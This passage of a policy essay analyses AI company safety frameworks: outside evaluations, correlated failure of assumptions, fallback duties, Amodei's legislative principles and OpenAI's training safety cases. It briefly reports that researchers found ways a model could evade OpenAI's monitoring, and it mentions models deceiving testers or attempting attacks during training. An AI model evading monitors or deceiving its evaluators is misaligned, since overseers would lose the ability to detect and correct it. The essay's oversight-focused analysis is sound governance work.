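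If Cotra is right, heavy redaction does more harm than it seems to, because each redacted report also deprives other researchers of an example to learn from. But companies can't publish everything she might want without helping their rivals or attackers. A sensible rule would require companies to publish evidence about misbehaviour and failed safeguards unless they give a specific reason not to, but allow them more freedom to hide how they train their models.

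Outside reviews would require a modest number of people in total. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of one person's time. If six companies each needed reviews of this size on four dangers twice a year, the 48 reviews would take about 1,300 weeks of work, or around 30 full-time reviewers. The real number would be higher, because somebody also has to build the tests and manage the teams.

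Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, roughly what Anthropic earned in nine hours in the third quarter. Even at $500,000 per person per year, that sum would pay for 30 reviewers for more than four years.

Suitable people are harder to find. Someone who can tell whether a training run was properly monitored has often worked at one of the companies, and may own its shares or hope to return. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which help but also leave fewer people eligible. Large consulting firms could supply more staff quickly, but they are probably better suited to checking who had access to a model's weights than to judging whether the model was deceiving its testers. EconoTimes reports Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators'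 expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### When the review changes nothing

A reviewer who checks only whether a company followed its procedures can miss problems with the substance. Anthropic's yearly compliance review covers only procedure, so it would not have caught the weak staff survey in the February report. METR found that problem by examining the reasoning. If the audits under the Illinois law or the White House accord also cover only procedure, they could easily fail to detect a missed trigger.

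An evaluator that depends on a company for access may gradually become less critical. After publishing a harsh report, it might leave a borderline criticism out of the next one to keep its access, even if nobody has threatened it. One protection is to review several companies together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which confidential details it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, so people would notice if a company dropped out after a bad result.

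A company can also read a critical review and carry on as before. Anthropic asks its reviewers to recommend ways of reducing risk, but its policy doesn't commit it to either following the recommendations or explaining why it hasn't. Even if a review publicly revealed a broken promise, the company might face no consequences.

Companies have responded to some findings, though. In a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several ways a model could avoid it, and reported that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since started monitoring those runs, but the Hugging Face incident gave it another strong reason to do so, and it is hard to say how much the test contributed. Five days after METR published its doubts, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold, but its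 own forecasts may have led it to that conclusion anyway.

### Signs that outside review works

How a company treats an evaluator after an unfavourable report would be the most informative sign of the evaluator's independence. If METR still has the same access to Anthropic a year after its November findings, the arrangement is more independent than Gyges fears. If a company shortens a contract, replaces the team or narrows its access soon after a criticism, other evaluators will notice.

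Refused requests are easier to count. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Every evaluator could do the same. Two refusals out of forty probably protect a few real secrets, but a company that refuses twenty is choosing what the reviewers find. An evaluator could inflate the count by asking for things it doesn't need, so the reasons matter too.

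An auditor could also list every recommendation in a public review and check after six months whether the company has adopted it, rejected it with a reason or ignored it. To track redaction, the auditor could measure the share of an evaluator's most important evidence that readers can see. In METR's November assessment, it was less than half. If that share rises as the evidence gets older, the company probably withheld the evidence for competitive reasons. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, and its terms will show whether the pilot was a first step towards the access Altman promised.

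## What happens when several assumptions fail together, and how could a framework allow for it?

Each of the seven assumptions might look fairly safe by itself, but a framework needs most of them to hold at once. If each had a 90% chance of holding for the next two years, and they were independent, the chance of all seven holding would be only about 48%.

The assumptions aren't independent, mainly because so many of them depend on how fast AI improves. The length of tasks AI can complete used to double about every seven months, and now doubles every 3.6 months. If a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law, task length grows about sixfold in that time on the old trend and 32-fold on the new one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes politics as slow.

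A company also loses more by waiting when progress is faster. If it pauses for six weeks, it now forgoes about 30% growth in task length, compared with 15% on the old trend. Its reviewers' reports and its information about rivals also go out of date sooner.

Suppose the assumptions share a cause of failure, which is fast progress. In four out of five two-year periods, progress is manageable and each assumption has a 98% chance of holding. In the remaining one, progress speeds up sharply and each has only a 58% chance. Each assumption's average chance of holding is still 90%.

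| Out of 1,000 two-year periods | Independent assumptions | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All seven hold | 478 | 699 |
| One or two fail | 496 | 176 |
| Three or more fail | 26 | 125 |

The numbers are invented, but any strong shared cause has a similar effect. The framework survives intact more than 48% of the time, but when it fails, it is much more likely to fail in several places. Backups also protect less, because the chance that an assumption and its backup both fail rises from 1% to about 3.6%. Once one assumption has failed, each of the others has a 36% chance of having failed too, so a warning sign about one is a reason to check them all.

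Some causes strengthen one assumption while weakening another. A slump in AI investment would give testers more time but leave companies with less money to pay for a delay. A shock can also strengthen several assumptions at once. The break-ins of summer 2026 probably contributed to OpenAI's new monitoring, the White House accord and the calls for joint restraint.

### A scenario: from faster progress to a weaker promise

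The following scenario is not a forecast. An imaginary company tests its models for hacking skills every six months and requires a threefold margin in task length. It has promised to secure any model over the threshold against state hackers.

| Month | What happens | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| January | The best model passes with exactly a threefold margin. The company starts using it for research, and the doubling time falls from 110 days to 75 | None yet |
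| May | The margin runs out about 119 days after the test. Nobody notices, because the next test is in July | Missed trigger |
| July | The test shows that the model is over the threshold. The promised security needs government help, which is nine months away | Impossible duty |
| August | Staff keep using the model without the promised security. The regulator has a backlog of reports and doesn't ask about it | Unpunished breach |
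| September | A rival releases a similar model. Its system card suggests weaker safeguards, so the company uses a clause that lets it relax its own, and launches | Waiver |
| October | Payments for new data centres fall due. The board replaces the security promise with a duty to argue that the risk is acceptable | Rewriting |

This story doesn't require anyone to lie, and the company could have coped with most of the failures one at a time. If the slow tests had been the only failure, the company would have discovered the problem in July and added the security. If the slow government had been the only failure, the company would have known in January that it had a few months to find another solution.

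One failure need not lead to the next. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within days of suspecting that it was dangerous, so it is too pessimistic to assume that every company would behave as this one does in August. August is also the easiest point at which to intervene, because the company could have limited who used the model without help from a government or a rival.

### Fallback duties and money set aside

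A framework could specify what the company must do if a promised safeguard turns out to be impossible. American nuclear plants operate under rules like this. If one of a plant's emergency diesel generators stops working, the operator must repair it within a set time, typically 72 hours but longer at some plants, or shut down the reactor. In the scenario, a similar rule might have required the company to move the model to an isolated network in July and limit access to a few dozen staff. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a sequence of this kind, ending in a pause, but the company dropped it.

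A fallback must not depend on the thing that has just failed. For example, a duty to move the model to a more secure data centre is useless if no data centre offers the required security. It is also hard to decide how strict a fallback should be, because a company may prefer a lenient one to the real safeguard, while a strict one makes it lose ground to less careful rivals. One answer is to make the fallback stricter every month, so that delaying the real safeguard becomes less attractive.

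An expensive duty is easier to carry out if the money for it is set aside beforehand. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they start mining. Regulators let some of the largest companies back this guarantee with their own finances instead of buying a bond. When the coal market slumped, three of those companies went bankrupt within nine months in 2015 and 2016. A safety reserve held in an AI company's own shares would similarly lose its value when the company most needed it.

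The sums involved can be modest, which weakens the objection that a careless rival would spend the same money on computers. The upper estimate for a six-week delay at Anthropic, $2.8 billion in the first quarter, is about 1% of the money the company had available after its share sale. Investors may also mind a delay less than executives fear. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced a six-week delay to its next model. One day's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else.

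A company can also give away authority in advance. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the main share index triggers a 15-minute trading halt on American stock exchanges, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. An AI company could let its safety committee stop a training run under similarly specific conditions. The committee might stop a harmless run, which is a good reason to limit the first halt to a week or two and require a new decision to extend it.

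### A default for unclear evidence

Frameworks could also specify what happens when nobody knows whether there is a problem. Many trains brake automatically if the driver collapses and stops holding or pressing a control, even though nobody has established what is wrong. OpenAI's treatment of Astra followed the same principle, since the restrictions began before the company had reached a conclusion.

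The weakness of such defaults is false alarms. Suppose a company has 20 training runs, and each has a 1% chance per day of stopping needlessly. One would stop about every five days, and the company's engineers would soon ask for a less sensitive alarm. They might be right, but they could also make the alarm miss too many real problems. Any change to the alarm should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for finishing the runs on time, and the company should record how many real problems the new setting would have missed.

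### Promises that depend on others

Under a conditional promise, no company has to hold back alone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. No country had to worry about being one of only two or three to comply. Members also report their production and trade every year.

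AI companies would need some equivalent of those reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing, including who ran each job, on which chips and with what data. They would sort this work into research that improves capabilities and everything else, and publish the share of computing that goes to each, perhaps every two weeks. They would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that they claim do not improve capabilities. An outside auditor would then verify the disclosure.

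In the example, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its computing and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. The company could therefore earn money from chips it had stopped using for research, if it had enough customers. This would both reduce the cost of delay and make it visible, which is valuable if both assumptions are under strain.

A company could game the proposal by labeling capabilities research as safety work, or by doing some of that research on computers it doesn't declare. Dean and Larsen think their basic method could not withstand this, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 20% might be using 26%, almost a third more than it promised but still far less than 66%.

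Growth in the company's total computing is a harder problem. If the total grew 3.3-fold, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one, so the company could keep its promise and still do as much capabilities research as before. A promise about absolute amounts would fix this, but companies would be much more reluctant to make one, and better algorithms would still gradually weaken it.

### Slower amendments and assumptions with owners

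The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution is a good precedent for the delay between loosening a rule and applying it. Under the amendment, a change in congressional pay can't take effect until after the next House election. Members can still vote for a raise, but they have to do so before they know whether they will be in office to receive it.

A 90-day wait would put AI executives in a similar position. In the scenario, the board would have had to propose its October amendment in July, when the company had only just discovered the problem, and the public would have had three months to object. A company could respond by loosening many rules early in case they became inconvenient. But it would have to guess which ones, and outsiders would see many unexplained exemptions.

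Rigidity is a more serious objection, especially if several things go wrong at once and an old rule turns out to be harmful. An emergency exception would solve this, but companies would want to use it in the years when the wait matters most. The exception could expire after 30 days unless an independent body renewed it.

Finally, a company could publish its assumptions, with an indicator and a named owner for each. The trustees of US Social Security similarly publish low, middle and high assumptions every year about births, wages and other things that affect the system's costs. In AI governance, the policy proposal *Radical Optionality* is a partial precedent because it states its own five assumptions. One is that governing well requires institutions that take a long time to build, so waiting for certainty may leave too little time to build them.

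An assumption's owner needs the power and knowledge to act. LawAI's *comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* recommend that AI laws name a capable body to update which models they cover, and give it the necessary information and expertise. One bill in Congress would go further and make a body outside the industry responsible for checking the assumption that AI auditors are independent of the companies they audit. According to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report every year on whether this was still true.

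Companies could game a published list by including only comfortable assumptions or choosing indicators that never turn red. Lawyers may also resist publishing a list of ways the company could fail. Independent reviewers should therefore be able to add an assumption that the company left out. The framework should also cover joint failure, for example by requiring a review of the whole document within two weeks if two indicators turn red. Otherwise the person responsible for each assumption might treat a problem as manageable because the other assumptions still seem to hold.

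### Amodei's five principles

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for AI legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the fullest summary outside the essay.

| Principle | Assumption it would remove or weaken | Assumption it would bring in |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | That testing before release is early enough | Somebody competent reads the assessments and can act on them |
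| Mandatory tests by agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases, training and internal use | That companies will apply their own rules | Agencies have enough staff and make fair, timely decisions |
| Embedded evaluators with roughly employee-like access at every frontier company | That companies will let outsiders in voluntarily | Enough independent evaluators exist |
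| A speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people involved | That safeguards can keep up with automated research | Regulators can tell which models are significantly more capable and what companies use them for |
| Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | That rivals will hold back voluntarily | Regulators can measure the pace, and foreign developers don't make the limits pointless |

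The first principle addresses a weakness in California's law, which puts little emphasis on near misses. The bill discussed in *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* would be stricter, requiring companies to report certain events, such as losing control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, within 72 hours even if they caused no harm.

The second and third principles depend on each other. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up, whereas METR has no such backing at Anthropic. This objection would lose much of its force if a government could block a model because of what evaluators found, but it would still apply if Congress passed only the third principle.

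For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors. Anthropic has begun with 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Suppose a company produces a new model every 60 days, and each makes research 20% faster than the last did. A 14-day wait would directly lower the average pace of research by about 4%. A 60-day wait would keep the company one model behind and lower the pace by about 17%.

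So the current wait hardly slows research, but it gives testers two weeks to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it starts to shape the next one. A company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant". To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a full wait, not just with its immediate predecessor. Dean and Larsen argue that their computing records could also help verify such waits.

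According to Ortutay, the fifth principle would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved correspondingly. This would bind careless American companies as well as careful ones. Amodei argues that one company operating unsafely could endanger the public even if most others operated safely. To try to keep China from catching up, he would use export controls on chips, limits on its remote access to data centres and a crackdown on distillation. If those measures partly failed, American companies would lose part of their lead and probably press for looser limits at home.

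The principles would replace several separate assumptions with one large assumption, that the government will read the assessments, license the testers, set the speed limit and enforce the thresholds. If Congress passed the law but didn't fund the agency, most of these protections would fail together. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised OpenAI's June blueprint because most of the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors it relied on did not exist yet, and Amodei's plan needs many of the same things.

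But he also wants to keep some backups that don't rely on a federal agency. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. State officials and courts can fail too, but a weak federal agency wouldn't automatically stop them from acting.

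Congress may not pass any of this soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Stanton quotes two academics who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

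### Anthropic's promised framework on pace

In its roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic plans a separate framework on the pace of development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company thinks policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how fast research proceeds. It aims to publish the framework by 15 January 2027, or to explain why it hasn't. It also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

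"Publish or explain" resembles the approach Britain has used for corporate governance since 1992, in which listed companies either follow a code or say why they don't. This approach is flexible and makes it awkward for a company to say nothing, but a weak explanation is enough to satisfy it. Anthropic could strengthen the January framework by promising now that any explanation will include a new date.

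A good pace framework would remove the assumption that a company is safe as long as each of its models is safe. It would matter immediately, because Anthropic decided in November that its pace had met the automated-research threshold, and it is unclear what that obliges the company to do. But the framework would depend on Anthropic's ability to measure its own pace. METR's estimates of the recent acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. If the framework required a slowdown at twice the normal rate, the choice of method could determine whether Anthropic had to slow down. Anthropic should therefore choose the method, and the evaluator who will check it, before it sees the next set of results.

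One company also has limited control over the pace of the field. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level appears in a country or internationally. Anthropic can delay its own models, but others may reach that level first. To avoid promising too much, the framework could separate what Anthropic will do alone from what it will do only once its rivals verifiably do the same.

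Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until January, when the framework is due, and Ortutay reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. If the framework applies to this model and says what progress is necessary before training starts, it will have a real effect from the first day. If it applies only to later models, Anthropic will still decide for itself how much progress is enough to start training this one.

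### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September make the most use of defaults. OpenAI writes that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), Bu's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The documentation covers three layers of protection: training the model to behave well, isolating it, and monitoring it. Somebody else then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The senior reviewers, each of whom can veto the run, include a head or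 vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

Once training has started, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause all affected runs immediately if it discovers something that could invalidate the safety case (a "defeater" in safety case theory), such as a new security flaw.

With these rules, the framework no longer assumes that danger begins with release. The company also depends less on somebody being awake, or brave enough to interrupt expensive work. In the scenario, the rules might have stopped the company in May if its monitoring had caught the model attempting an attack. They would have had no effect if the model had become more capable without setting off an alert.

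The vetoes add the assumption that the reviewers judge independently. If three people each had a 50% chance of spotting a bad safety case, and their judgements were independent, the chance that at least one would veto it would be 87.5%. If all three relied on the same flawed summary, or faced the same pressure to finish the run, that chance could be close to 50%. The dissent report helps if its author has separate access to the evidence and a career that doesn't depend on the training team.

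OpenAI also makes a senior leader directly responsible for each run's safety case and incident response, and includes this in performance reviews. That gives the leader a reason to take safety seriously, but also to classify fewer events as incidents. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of how models behave in training, testing and internal use, and auditors with enough access to verify the safety case. With both, an auditor could look for incidents the leader left out.

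OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them within weeks, which was reasonable given how much it had learned that summer. But the company could relax the rule on unanswered alerts before its next large run as easily as it wrote the rule. When OpenAI puts these practices into its new framework, it could require a delay before changes to the two pause rules take effect, so that a team whose run has just stopped can't get a rule changed in time to restart the run.
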